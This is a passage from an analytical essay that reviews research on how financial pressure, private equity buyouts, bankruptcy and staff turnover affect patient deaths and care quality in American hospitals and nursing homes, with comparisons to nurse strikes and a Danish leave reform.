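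The hospitals kept their doctors and gave them more patients, which left less time for each patient. This did not require cutting a safety budget, and such a cut might have been hard to find anyway. *An Exploratory Analysis of the Association between Hospital Quality Measures* reports that, about twenty years ago, up to 92% of hospital leaders said they had no separate budget line for patient safety. Overworked doctors presumably also have less time for tasks such as checking new software, though the researchers did not measure that.

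Several other results support the claim that credit was the cause. Hospitals with more cash before the shock increased admissions less, and their care declined less. The effects were concentrated among hospitals whose banks had nearly failed the test and so had the most reason to cut risky lending. Other hospitals in the same city, with no loans from a tested bank, changed little. Of the 505 hospitals, 416 were exposed through the first round of tests in 2012, around the time some states began to expand Medicaid, but if that expansion had caused the decline, neighbouring hospitals should have declined too. The results also held when the researchers compared hospitals only with others in the same region and year.

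Scarce cash explains this pattern better than limited liability does, since patients were harmed within 30 days. The researchers also found stronger effects at hospitals that earned a larger share of their region's inpatient revenue. They suggest that these hospitals had less reason to fear that patients would go elsewhere, so concern for their reputation did less to protect patients.

### Debt that fell due in 2008

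Borrowing became much more expensive at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. A hospital that had to replace a large loan that year came under financial pressure, while one whose loans ran until 2012 could wait. Which hospitals had to refinance in 2008 was mostly luck, because they had agreed their repayment dates before anyone expected a crisis.

Gao and colleagues used this accident of timing to study hospitals in California. They counted a hospital as affected if more than 20% of its long-term debt fell due in 2008, and matched it with hospitals of similar size and leverage that had less debt coming due. Their main sample contains 7.1 million stays at 125 non-profit and 52 for-profit hospitals between 2005 and 2010.

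The in-hospital death rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points more at affected hospitals than at the others. Nearly all of this came from for-profit hospitals, where the rate rose by 0.4 points more than at affected non-profit hospitals. The average rate was 2.3%, and the non-profits showed no significant increase. These figures are roughly consistent, since for-profit hospitals treated about 18% of the patients and an effect of 0.4 points confined to them would raise the overall death rate by about 0.07 points.

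To check whether sicker patients had ended up at the struggling for-profit hospitals for some other reason, the researchers looked only at patients admitted through the emergency department, who rarely choose where an ambulance takes them. Among these patients, the gap between for-profit and non-profit hospitals doubled to 0.8 points. The gap also remained when the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis who had the same procedure, which suggests the difference lay in how well staff carried out the treatment. Affected for-profit hospitals had cut spending on medical staff and equipment more than non-profit ones. The additional deaths were concentrated among patients with dangerous conditions and those on public insurance.

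Gao and colleagues point to savings to explain why non-profit hospitals protected their patients better. American law forbids non-profit hospitals to pay profits to owners, so they tend to accumulate cash. They held more cash than the for-profit hospitals, and deaths rose less at hospitals with plenty of cash. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in money from donors or government, so outside help does not explain the result. If savings, rather than greater concern for patients, are the whole explanation, a for-profit hospital with equally large reserves should protect its patients about as well.

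The researchers also studied a case where financial pressure eased. In 2013 the rating agency S&P began to subtract a borrower's cash from its debt when it calculated leverage. Hospitals with a lot of cash then looked less indebted and could borrow more, although nothing about their patients had changed. Deaths fell afterward at for-profit hospitals but not at non-profit ones. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to something peculiar to the crisis.

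The two credit studies differ somewhat on non-profit hospitals. In the bank stress test study, care generally got worse at both types of hospital, though more at for-profit ones. One possible reason is that Aghamolla and colleagues found loans stayed more expensive in later years, and savings that get a hospital through one bad year may not cover several. Another is that the California result is based on only 52 for-profit hospitals. Gao and colleagues also calculated their margin of error as though each hospital's successive years were independent, which can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

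### Cuts in payments and losses on investments

Hospitals can also lose income when the government pays them less. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 cut Medicare's payments just as private insurers were demanding steep discounts. According to *Advances in Patient Safety*, the 25th-percentile margin among Florida hospitals fell from -1.34% in 1996 to -5.98% in 1999, while the 75th-percentile margin fell only from 10.30% to 9.22%. So pressure on the whole industry can reduce margins most at hospitals that are already losing money.

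The cutbacks in equipment and accreditation standards that Bazzoli and colleagues found happened in the same period. But they measured pressure by changes in a hospital's revenue per patient and cash flow, not by how much it lost because of the law. A hospital that lost money through its own mistakes would also count as pressured, so the study is weaker evidence about cause than the credit studies. The Florida researchers also cite Shen (2003), which found that financial pressure worsened outcomes for heart-attack patients in an earlier period, 1985 to 1994.

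The crash of 2008 reduced many non-profit hospitals' income in another way, by shrinking their investments. The effects on care look weaker in this case. According to Aghamolla and colleagues' summary, Dranove and colleagues (2017) found that the average non-profit hospital did not raise its prices but offered fewer unprofitable services, while hospitals with more bargaining power did the reverse. In a 2019 version of their paper, Adelino and colleagues found no general shift towards more profitable procedures, only a shift among the hospitals that had lost the most. Gao and colleagues cite the later, published version as evidence that non-profit hospitals did move towards more lucrative treatments.

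Neither of these studies measured harm to patients directly. Closing an unprofitable service can hurt people who needed it without changing the hospital's death rate, because they are no longer its patients. A more profitable procedure may be just as good for the patient. The studies show that hospitals have several ways to cope with a loss, and some are safer for patients than others. The effect of market power seems to vary. It let some hospitals raise prices after the crash instead of cutting services, but after the stress tests, care worsened more at hospitals with larger market shares.

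### What a margin can predict about one hospital

A single hospital's margin is a very poor guide to its safety. In 2018 the middle half of the hospitals studied by Enumah and colleagues had operating margins between −9.7% and 5.9%, a range of 15.6 points. The gap in margin between the best and worst hospitals for readmissions was less than one point, so many excellent hospitals must lose money while many poor ones earn plenty.

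Margins also change quickly. In the Florida study of Medicare patients, 71% of hospitals moved between the four margin categories at least once in four years. A hospital that loses money one year may no longer be losing money when it is inspected.

Chance makes the effect even harder to spot at a single hospital. The average hospital in that study performed about 500 major operations on Medicare patients a year. At the average death rate, 13 of those patients would die, and at a rate 24% higher, 16 would. But the yearly number commonly varies by three or four in either direction by chance, so an inspector could not tell from one year's deaths whether the hospital was dangerous.

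Margins are somewhat more useful for deciding which group of hospitals to inspect first. About a quarter of the Florida patients had their surgery at hospitals that lost money. If patients at all the other hospitals did as well as those at the most profitable ones, the loss-making hospitals would account for about 29% of the deaths. A regulator who inspected only those hospitals would therefore miss the ones where most of the deaths occurred.

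Margins rose at many of the hospitals hit by the bank stress tests, so a regulator looking for falling margins would have missed them. The credit studies suggest other warning signs, such as little cash, a large debt due soon, and more patients per doctor. But the researchers used these measures to explain average effects across hundreds of hospitals, and did not test how well the measures would identify a dangerous hospital.

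## Private equity purchases, staffing cuts and patient deaths

The hospitals in the credit studies came under pressure because their banks or the credit markets changed. In a private equity buyout, the new owners create the pressure, often at an organisation that was paying its bills without trouble. Buyouts therefore help to show how demands from owners and lenders affect an organisation that was not already short of cash.

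### How a buyout creates pressure

A private equity firm buys a company partly with money raised from investors but mostly with debt that the company takes on. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) cites a typical ratio of five dollars of debt to one dollar of investors' money. Suppose a nursing home has $10 million in annual revenue and makes a 2% profit, or $200,000, which is about normal for the industry. A firm buys the home for $6 million, borrowing $5 million of that at 8%. The home now owes $400,000 a year in interest, which is $200,000 more than its profit. Nursing staff account for about half of a home's running costs, so covering the shortfall from that budget alone would mean cutting it by about 4%.

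The fund may also charge management fees to the home, or sell its building and leave the home to rent it back. The Carlyle Group bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and borrowed roughly three-quarters of the price. Four years later it sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion. Repaying the original debt of about $4.7 billion would have left $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the investors had put in, while they still owned the business. The chain eventually could not pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

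Fund managers are also under pressure to raise profits quickly. They typically receive 20% of the gain when they sell a company, and they usually hold it for three to seven years because most funds must return investors' money within ten. Cutting staff raises a nursing home's profit immediately, while the damage to its reputation may take years to appear.

Gupta and colleagues found these costs in the accounts of American nursing homes. After a buyout, interest payments rose by about 224%, rent by 77% and management fees by 5.7%, compared with other for-profit homes. Neither revenue nor net income changed noticeably, which implies the homes spent less on other things. The cost reports have many gaps, so they don't show where all the savings came from, but the researchers infer that money moved from staffing to payments that benefit the fund.

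### Hospitals after a buyout

*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and colleagues, 2025) compared 49 American hospitals that private equity firms bought with 293 similar hospitals they did not. The records covered about 7 million emergency visits and 880,000 intensive-care stays by Medicare patients between 2009 and 2019. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* reports that the acquired hospitals cut full-time employees by 11.6% and salary spending by 16.6% relative to the others. The table also includes transfer figures from HealthDay's *Drop in hospital salaries, staffing reported after private equity acquisitions* (2025).

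| Change relative to hospitals without a buyout | Emergency department | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spending | −18% | −16% |
| Transfers to other hospitals | +4.2% | +10.6% |
| Deaths | +7 per 10,000 visits, from 52 | No significant change |

Seven more deaths on a base of 52 is a rise of about 13%. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a p-value of 0.009, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The average acquired hospital had roughly 1,900 of these visits a year, so the rise amounts to about 1.3 deaths a year on top of 10.

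Part of each gap comes from improvement at the comparison hospitals. Medical Economics' *Study: Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments* reports that staffing rose and emergency deaths fell there. The death rate at the acquired hospitals therefore rose by less than 7 per 10,000.

A shortage of cash before the purchase is unlikely to explain the harm. The acquired hospitals had been in no greater financial distress than the others, and their clinical results had been no worse. Miller also describes a 2024 study by Song and colleagues, which found that private equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals because these can carry more debt. But Kannan and colleagues did not compare buyouts with other takeovers, so some of the harm could come from the disruption that any change of owner causes.

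Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that transfers to other hospitals increased, particularly among sicker patients. A transferred patient can't die in the first hospital's emergency department, so more transfers should have lowered its death count. As an invented example, suppose 500 of every 10,000 visitors are very ill and 8% of them die in the department. Transferring 20 more of them would reduce its recorded deaths by 1.6 without any improvement in care. Deaths rose anyway, so the figure of 7 may understate the harm to the patients who stayed.

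But emergency deaths can also rise without more people dying. Kannan and colleagues point out that salary cuts in intensive care may reduce the number of open beds, leaving critically ill patients waiting in the emergency department. Some who would have died in intensive care then die there instead. The flat death rate in intensive care is just as ambiguous. If more of the sickest patients were elsewhere and care was as good as before, the rate should have fallen. Counting deaths within 30 days among everyone who came to the hospital, wherever they went next, would better measure how many more people died.

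An earlier paper by Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, made a similar comparison for Medicare patients on hospital wards. Adverse events such as falls and infections rose by 25.4% relative to hospitals without a buyout, according to *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*. Transfers are unlikely to explain this, since patients who leave sooner have less time to fall or catch an infection. A more serious problem is that researchers usually have to rely on hospitals to record these events. A new owner that kept more thorough records would appear to cause more harm, although few owners have much reason to look for their own mistakes. The events are also rare, so the rise may involve only a small number of patients, and it doesn't show that more of them died.

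Patients' ratings also got worse. BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025), a release from the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that ratings at acquired hospitals fell further behind each year after the purchase. This suggests that the upheaval of a new owner was not the whole problem, since the gap should then have narrowed as staff got used to the change.

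Buyouts may also affect people the hospital no longer treats. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 acquired hospitals with 290 others and found that the acquired hospitals' share of births among Medicaid patients fell by 12%. Medicaid generally pays less than private insurance, so a hospital loses little by treating fewer of these patients.

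### Nursing homes after a buyout

Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2004 and 2015, and compared them with other for-profit homes. Their data covered 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients, most of whom were recovering from hospital treatment. About one in six patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

The researchers first compared changes at each home after its buyout with changes at other homes over the same years. The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the acquired homes had also begun admitting healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for help with daily tasks, which could hide some of the harm.

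To deal with this, the researchers used distance, much as Antill and colleagues did for bankrupt homes. They measured how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to any other home. Living five miles closer raised the chance of going to one by 2.6 percentage points. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised a patient's chance of dying by about 2 percentage points, or 11%.

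That estimate depends on very small differences between neighbourhoods. If an extra 2.6% of patients go to homes where the risk of death is 2 points higher, the neighbourhood's death rate rises by 0.05 points, or 5 deaths per 10,000 patients. A slight difference in patients' health could produce a gap that small. However, the researchers found that patients who lived farther from private equity homes were, if anything, very slightly sicker, which would make private equity homes look safer than they are. When they reran the analysis with false, earlier buyout dates, they found little or no effect.

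The gap between 2% and 11% is harder to explain. Among patients whom the researchers classed as high-risk, 29% died, against 14% of the rest. Healthier admissions could hide 1.7 points of harm only if the change in patients was equivalent to cutting acquired homes' share of high-risk patients from 27% to about 16%. That seems like a large change, and it would have to be invisible in the records, because the simple comparison already adjusts for age and 17 kinds of disease. The distance method may also mainly measure the effect on patients who go to whichever home is nearest, and they may be more vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the average patient would suffer about as much, but this estimate depends on further assumptions.

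The staffing figures fit the smaller estimate better. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked 2.8% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. Registered nurses, who have more training, worked about 10% more, but they are a small part of the workforce, so total hours still fell by 1.2%. Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the loss of frontline hours would raise the death rate by 0.25 points. That would explain most of the smaller estimate of a 0.3-point rise, but only an eighth of the larger estimate of 2 points.

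Either the smaller estimate is closer to the truth, or buyouts also harmed patients in other ways. Longer stays are one possible way. Medicare pays in full for only the first 20 days, and acquired homes kept patients longer who would otherwise have left early. Gupta and colleagues calculate 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years from the larger estimate, while the smaller one would imply about 3,400.

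They also tried to find out which part of a buyout causes the harm. Nurse staffing and overall quality ratings fell more at homes that had reported larger liabilities per bed before the purchase, which the researchers take as a sign that debt was important. But the cost-report line they used also includes fund balances, roughly the owners' own stake, so it may measure the size of a home's finances rather than how much it owed. If the deadline for resale were the main cause, older funds should have made deeper cuts, but the researchers found no significant difference by fund age. Funds that specialised in health care had larger effects than general ones, perhaps because they knew better where to save money.

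### When nurses leave for other reasons

A buyout changes a home's debts, managers and patients as well as its staffing, so studying buyouts can't isolate the effect of having fewer staff. Comparing homes with different staffing levels is also inconclusive, because homes with sicker residents need more staff. *Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited* describes the results of such comparisons as mixed. Better evidence comes from events that removed nurses for reasons unrelated to how sick the patients were.

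*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examines nurses' strikes at hospitals in New York State. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital, and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days, than the researchers would have expected without a strike. The details below come from the paper's 2010 draft, in which the effects were slightly larger (19.4% and 6.5%).

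The draft covers 50 strikes at 43 hospitals. Half of the strikes lasted 19 days or less. The researchers had the exact date of every admission, so they could compare each hospital during its strike with the same hospital at other times and with other hospitals in its region. Normally 1.86% of patients died within ten days of admission. During strikes the rate rose by about 0.36 percentage points, which comes to 138 additional deaths among the 38,228 patients admitted.

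Admissions fell sharply during strikes, but the patients' age, income, insurance and severity of illness did not change significantly, which suggests that hospitals were not left with only the sickest patients. If healthier patients had gone to nearby hospitals instead, death rates there should have fallen, but they did not. Death rates had also not been rising in the 20 days before the strikes, which is some evidence that the strikes did not break out at hospitals already in decline.

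Financial pressure played some part in these disputes. In 1999, Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island refused its nurses the raise they wanted, and managers blamed losses from cuts in Medicare payments. But a hospital's finances don't suddenly worsen when a strike starts and recover when it ends, so they can't easily explain the deaths.

Patients received about as many procedures during strikes as at other times, which suggests that the hospitals gave the same treatments less well. The effect was concentrated among patients whose conditions need a lot of nursing. Newspapers reported that hospitals hired replacement nurses in 13 of the strikes. Admissions at those hospitals did not fall, but the death rate rose by 0.31 points, nearly as much as in the other strikes. Restoring the number of nurses evidently did not restore the quality of care. A spokeswoman for Central Suffolk said that working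 with replacements was not the same as working with people who had been there for five or ten years.

A new owner usually cuts staff by about a tenth and keeps it at the lower level, so a Danish reform is a closer comparison than a strike, which removes most of a hospital's nurses overnight. From 1994, parents in Denmark could take up to a year of paid leave for each child under nine, and many nurses did. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) found that the number of working nurses fell by 15% in hospitals and 10% in nursing homes. Employers could not raise pay to attract replacements, because national agreements set nurses' wages. The paper compared parts of the health service that lost more nurses with parts that lost fewer.

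Many more nursing home residents died when nurse numbers fell. Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021) reports that each 1% fall in nurse numbers raised the one-year death rate among residents aged 85 and over by 1.9%, so a 10% fall would raise it by about 19%. Friedrich and Hackmann's 2017 draft estimated a smaller effect, with deaths rising 13% after a 12% fall in nurses, or 1,700 more deaths a year for 1,200 fewer nurses.

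The draft also examines why deaths rose. Danish nursing homes rarely had a doctor present, so nurses had to notice when a resident was getting worse and needed to go to hospital. After the reform, fewer of the sickest residents went to hospital, and more died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. In the later years, some residents who could manage at home left, so those who remained were probably frailer. This may explain some of the later rise in deaths, but deaths also rose in the first three years.

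Danish hospitals lost a larger share of their nurses, but Friedrich and Hackmann found no rise in hospital deaths, though readmissions after heart attacks did increase. The hospitals still had doctors to make the most difficult decisions. They also spread out their nurses' leave, sent some less urgent patients to hospitals with more staff, and put off adopting new technology that would have taken up staff time. So a hospital can lose 15% of its nurses without more patients dying if it has time to adjust and can reduce its workload. The emergency departments in Kannan and colleagues' study may have been less able to do this because they can't schedule their patients.

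The Danish figures don't transfer directly to American buyouts. The missing Danish nurses had university degrees and were closest to American registered nurses, whose hours rose after nursing-home buyouts. If the Danish estimate applied to these American nurses, deaths in those homes should have fallen. American homes mostly cut the hours of less-trained staff, whom Danish homes managed to replace. The strikes and the Danish reform show that a shortage of nurses can kill patients, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when an owner replaces some assistants with a few more registered nurses.

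### Buyouts that did no measurable harm

Several studies of nursing homes have found little or no decline in care after a buyout. Gupta and colleagues cite Huang and Bowblis (2019), who followed long-term residents of five chains in Ohio and also used distance to deal with patient selection. They found little evidence of worse care, though they did not examine deaths. In another study that Gupta and colleagues cite, buyouts increased nurse staffing in markets with many competing homes and reduced it in markets with few. During the Covid-19 pandemic, homes owned by private equity firms did as well as others or better. Outside health care, researchers have linked buyouts to fewer workplace injuries.

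The main counter-evidence among hospital patients is a fall in heart-attack deaths. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* covers more than 21 million Medicare patients with one of five conditions. After a buyout, the 30-day death rate among heart-attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to other hospitals. Results for the other four conditions did not change significantly. The fall contradicts the rise in emergency deaths less directly than it seems to, because patients who die in the emergency department never become inpatients. The inpatient death rate would also fall without any improvement in care if acquired hospitals sent more of their sickest heart-attack patients elsewhere.

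Better equipment could also explain the result, because heart-attack patients often need a catheter laboratory, where doctors open blocked arteries. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) examined German hospitals acquired by any type of buyer between 2012 and 2016. The death rate from heart attacks fell 1.24 percentage points from a typical 12.8%, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The share of acquired hospitals with a catheter laboratory rose 6.6 percentage points relative to other hospitals, and nurse staffing rose for about two years. Deaths from stroke did not change significantly.

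The new laboratories can't explain the whole fall in the death rate. To do so, they would have had to cut the rate by almost 19 percentage points at the hospitals that gained one, when fewer than 13% of patients were dying beforehand. Better management or the additional nurses may have contributed. The acquired hospitals may also have been on course to add laboratories anyway, since there was a borderline sign of a different trend before the purchases.

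Bayindir and colleagues argue that a purchase can help in Germany because the state fixes hospital prices, which are below cost for some hospitals. Such a hospital can't raise its prices or save up for equipment, so an owner with capital relieves its cash shortage. A financially sound American hospital has no such shortage, and a buyout leaves it with debt from its own purchase. If private equity firms bought more hospitals that were failing for lack of money, their average effect on patients might be better. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that some nursing homes that investors have passed over might benefit from a buyout.

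## Nursing homes in distress and bankruptcy

A buyout can leave a nursing home with more debt than it can repay, but in 96% of the bankruptcies that Antill and colleagues examined, no private equity firm had bought the home in the previous ten years.

Earlier studies mostly compared poorer nursing homes with richer ones. *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance* describes two. In one, inspectors cited homes with low profit margins more often for repeated failures of infection control. In the other, residents of the financially weakest quarter of Florida homes had worse outcomes, such as more use of urinary catheters. As with hospitals, bad management could explain both the low margins and the poor care. Bankruptcy filings provide better evidence because each has an exact date, so researchers can look for a sudden change in care around that date.

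### Experienced staff left

Antill and colleagues compared staffing at 481 homes that filed for bankruptcy with staffing at 2,257 that did not. The bankrupt homes filed under Chapter 11, which lets a US firm keep running while it renegotiates its debts, which usually takes one or two years.

Nursing hours should have fallen if owners had responded by spending less on care. They fell by less than 1% in the first year, which could easily be chance, and by about 2% after that. The number of residents also dropped slightly, so hours per resident fell even less. The mix of registered nurses, practical nurses and nursing assistants stayed about the same.

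But more of the staff were new. Turnover is high even in normal times. A home with 100 beds loses about 74 workers a year, more than the 63 who work there in a typical week. In the year after a filing, departures rose by 10%, or about eight more people, while the homes hired about six more than usual. The number of workers who had done at least 60 shifts at the home, on average 49 per 100 beds, fell by 1.4 in the first year and by 3.2 after that. Newcomers' share of nursing hours, usually about 18%, rose by two percentage points at first and by just over three later.

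Experienced workers seem to have quit, rather than been laid off and replaced with cheaper ones. Average hourly wages rose by 2.4% after a filing, and the homes relied more on contract workers, who cost more and whom researchers generally consider less effective. Contract workers' share of nursing hours rose by about a third in the first year, though only from about 2.5% to just over 3%. The loss of experienced staff was also about twice as large in counties with many competing nursing homes as in counties with fewer. Workers are more likely to quit when they can easily find another job, whereas an owner who wanted to save money would have no obvious reason to lay off more people in those counties.

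The nursing-home chain Senior Care Centers shows how bankruptcy can drive workers away. A bankrupt firm can pay staff for new work, but it needs special permission to pay wages it owed before filing. The chain asked for permission and warned the court that some employees would otherwise leave. Its creditors blocked the payment about four months later, and many staff left around then.

### Harm to residents

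At the first inspection after a bankruptcy filing, state inspectors cited homes for 0.69 more violations than the researchers would have expected without the filing, compared with an average of 6.4. This estimate is only marginally significant, but citations related to nursing rose more clearly, by 44%. Inspectors cited more homes for having too few staff, even though staffing hours had barely changed. Because inspectors judge staffing by what they see during the visit, Antill and colleagues interpret these citations as a sign that new staff did the work less well. However, the largest increase among the nursing citations was for failing to post staffing numbers where residents could read them, which may reflect disorganised management more than bad care.

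To measure harm to patients, the researchers applied the distance method described earlier to records of almost ten million Medicare patients. They counted a home as recently bankrupt if it had filed in the previous three years. In the table, hospital stays and deaths cover the first 90 days after admission, and the other outcomes come from an assessment at about 30 days.

| Outcome | Average | Change at a recently bankrupt home | Change relative to the average |
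|---|---|---|---|
| Went to hospital | 34.7% | +1.44 points | +4.1% |
| Days in hospital | 3.7 | +0.29 | +7.9% |
| Died | 15.1% | No significant change | |
| Physically restrained | 2.0% | +1.5 points | +77% |
| Had a bedsore | 14.3% | +2.0 points | +14% |
| Had a catheter | 8.0% | No significant change | |

The percentage rise in restraints looks much larger than the others because homes rarely use them. Out of every 100 patients, one or two more went to hospital, one or two more were in restraints and two more had bedsores. Staff can prevent most bedsores by moving patients every two hours, which often takes two people. Restraining patients by tying them down or raising bedrails saves staff time. The increases in bedsores and restraints are therefore consistent with staff being unable to keep up with their work.

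Hospital days rose by a larger percentage than admissions, so new staff sending residents to hospital just to be safe probably doesn't explain the rise. If the additional patients accounted for all the additional days, each would have spent about 20 days in hospital, compared with the usual 11. Either these patients were unusually ill or others stayed longer than they otherwise would have.

Antill and colleagues' margin of error for deaths allows for a rise of up to about 0.65 percentage points, though they describe the result as precise. That rules out an effect as large as Gupta and colleagues' higher estimate for private equity buyouts, 2 points, but not their lower estimate, 0.3 points. Hospitals may also have kept deaths down by saving some residents who had received poor care in bankrupt homes. In the Danish nursing homes that lost nurses, fewer of the sickest residents reached a hospital,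 and more of them died.

### What nursing-home workers expected

Payroll records don't show why people left or whether their replacements made more mistakes, so in late 2022 Antill and colleagues asked 247 current and former nursing-home workers about both in an online experiment.

In one part of the study, participants read about a nurse caring for a patient, for example checking the blood pressure and glucose of a woman recovering from a stroke. The researchers told a random half of participants that the nurse had worked at the home for a year, and the other half that she had worked there for a week. Participants put the chance of a harmful mistake at 22.1% for the one-year nurse and 9.7 percentage points higher for the one-week nurse. They expected the work to take the one-year nurse 43 minutes and the one-week nurse six minutes longer.

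The other part described a job like the participant's last one, with an employer that was solvent, at 25% risk of bankruptcy within a year, or already bankrupt. If the employer was solvent, 38% of participants said they would look for another job. That share was 25 points higher if the employer was at risk of bankruptcy and 29 points higher if it was bankrupt. Participants worried most that the home would close. Workers usually can't see a private firm's accounts, so a filing may drive people away largely because they learn from it about trouble that already existed. If so, an employer whose problems are public could lose staff long before it files.

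The experiment measured what experienced workers believe, not how often newcomers hurt patients. Those beliefs can be exaggerated. Participants expected 47% more of their colleagues to quit a bankrupt home than a solvent one, but payroll records show that departures rose by only 10%.

The researchers conclude that bankruptcy harms patients through staff turnover, but turnover probably explains only part of the harm. Newcomers' share of nursing hours rose by about 3.3 percentage points. If each hour that shifted to a newcomer carried the 9.7-point higher risk from the survey, mistakes would rise by about 0.3 points, or 1.4% of the usual rate, whereas hospital admissions rose by 4.1% and the use of restraints by 77%. This calculation leaves out the time experienced staff lose to training newcomers and the greater workload of registered nurses who stayed. Changes of ownership, which became slightly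 more common several months after a filing, may also have affected care.

Another reason for doubt is that after the first inspection, bankrupt homes received no more citations than other homes, although they had lost even more of their experienced staff by then. Inspectors require homes to fix the violations they find, which may have kept later citations down. The later estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a lasting problem.

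### Cutting care and losing competence

Corner-cutting, as defined earlier, means spending less on preventing harm because of pressure. The bankrupt homes don't fit that definition well, because they kept staffing hours almost constant and paid more for each hour. They still lost competence that they were trying to keep, so financial pressure can make an organisation less safe without anyone deciding to spend less on safety.

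These two processes should leave different traces in an organisation's records:

| In the records | Owners cut care | Experienced people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Cost per hour | Falls or stays the same | Rises |
| Qualifications | Shift towards cheaper staff | Stay about the same |
| Experience at this organisation | May not change | Falls |
| Where the effect is largest | Where customers have few alternatives | Where workers have many alternatives |

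A regulator who tracked only spending or headcount would miss the second process. An AI developer could similarly lose its most experienced safety researchers without cutting its safety budget. The remedies also differ. An inspector can order a home to restore the hours it has cut, but can't order people who knew the residents to come back. Paying overdue wages at once might persuade some staff to stay.

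A year before they filed, the bankrupt homes already had about 4% fewer nursing hours than the homes the researchers matched them with. Their owners may have cut staffing earlier, when money first became tight, and overworked employees may then have been more willing to quit when the home went bankrupt. Or these homes may always have had fewer staff. The study measures what changed after a filing, so it can't show which explanation is right or rule out that owners in financial distress cut care.

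Bankruptcy is also too rare to identify most of the dangerous homes. Antill and colleagues found 727 homes that filed for bankruptcy over about ten years, in an industry with more than 15,000 homes. They cite a federal report that poor care harms or kills one in three Medicare patients in nursing homes, so most of that harm must happen in homes that never file.

### Short of cash in a pandemic

During Covid-19, many nursing homes suddenly had to buy protective equipment and might not have had the cash. An industry group estimated in April 2020 that following official guidance on masks and gowns would cost a 100-bed home $10,000 a day, nearly half of what Medicaid paid per day for 100 residents. Suppliers also began to demand payment in advance.

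Begley and Weagley (2021), in *Firm Finances and the Spread of COVID-19*, compared 7,347 American nursing homes with others in the same county. The average home had enough cash for 24 days of expenses. By October 2020, 73% had had at least one infected resident. A home at the 25th percentile for cash was 2.3 percentage points more likely to have had a case than one at the 75th percentile. The difference is small, and well-run homes may both hold more cash and control infections better.

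The researchers therefore also looked at a loss of income that homes had not caused. When hospitals stopped planned operations such as hip replacements, nursing homes lost the Medicare patients they would have received for recovery. Medicare paid about $540 a day for each patient, against $220 from Medicaid, so homes that relied on Medicare lost the most. Each additional 10 percentage points in a home's pre-pandemic share of Medicare patients was associated with a 3.2-point higher probability of having a case. Bad management is unlikely to explain this, because homes with more Medicare patients had better quality ratings. The number of residents also fell more in these homes, which should have reduced the risk of infection.

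Homes with less cash were also worse at stopping the virus from passing between staff and residents. This pattern and the main result were both stronger at small homes, which probably find it harder to borrow. The published version, *Firm Finances and the Spread of COVID-19* (Begley and Weagley, 2023), adds evidence on supplies of protective equipment that suggests homes short of money invested less in protection. A shortage of cash seems a more likely explanation for the poorer infection control than a loss of experienced staff, and homes that couldn't pay for masks may not have had much choice.

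Deliberate cost-cutting may have played a larger part in the care home deaths studied in *How Deadly Is Financial Leverage?* (Morris, Phalippou and Wu, 2025). In the first wave of the pandemic, before government support arrived, care homes with heavy debts had twice the death rate of homes without debt. The indebted homes cut costs more aggressively and also lost the most cash. Homes controlled by private equity firms had higher death rates too, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for debt. Owners choose how much to borrow, so the comparison doesn't prove that debt caused the deaths. According to Saïd Business School's *Families choosing a care home need better information on finances*, debt made a material difference only in an extreme shock.

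Begley and Weagley, by contrast, found no significant link between infections and either leverage or profit margins. The results may differ because Morris and colleagues counted leases and looked at how the companies that run the homes are organised. A home that has sold its building may show little debt in its own accounts but still owe rent every month. Begley and Weagley suggest another reason, which is that leverage alone is a poor predictor of which nursing homes will get into financial distress. They cite *Predicting Nursing Home Financial Distress Using the Altman Z-Score*, by Lord, Landry and colleagues.

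### Owners who only look poor

A deeper problem with nursing-home accounts is that the inflated rents and management fees described earlier hide profits in other companies with the same owners. Gandhi and Olenski found that the rent typically begins when an owner sells the home's building to another of their companies for far less than it is worth, and the home then rents it back.

Illinois makes homes report these payments, so the researchers could see how a home's costs changed when it began to pay a related company. Property costs rose by an average of $1,744 per bed a year, or 42%, and management costs by $1,124 per bed, or 25%. The estimates assume that the homes did not get better buildings or management for the money, which is plausible because the buildings and owners stayed the same and there was little sign that care or operations changed.

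These payments can make a healthy home look distressed. If a home with 100 beds, $4 million of assets and an Altman Z-score of 2.2 started to pay the average mark-ups on rent and management, its yearly profit would fall by about $287,000, or 7% of its assets. Profit has a weight of 6.72 in the formula, so the score would drop by about 0.5, to 1.7. That is below the usual cut-off of 1.8, although the home's owner would be no poorer. Lord and colleagues calculated their scores from Medicare cost reports, which don't correct for such payments.

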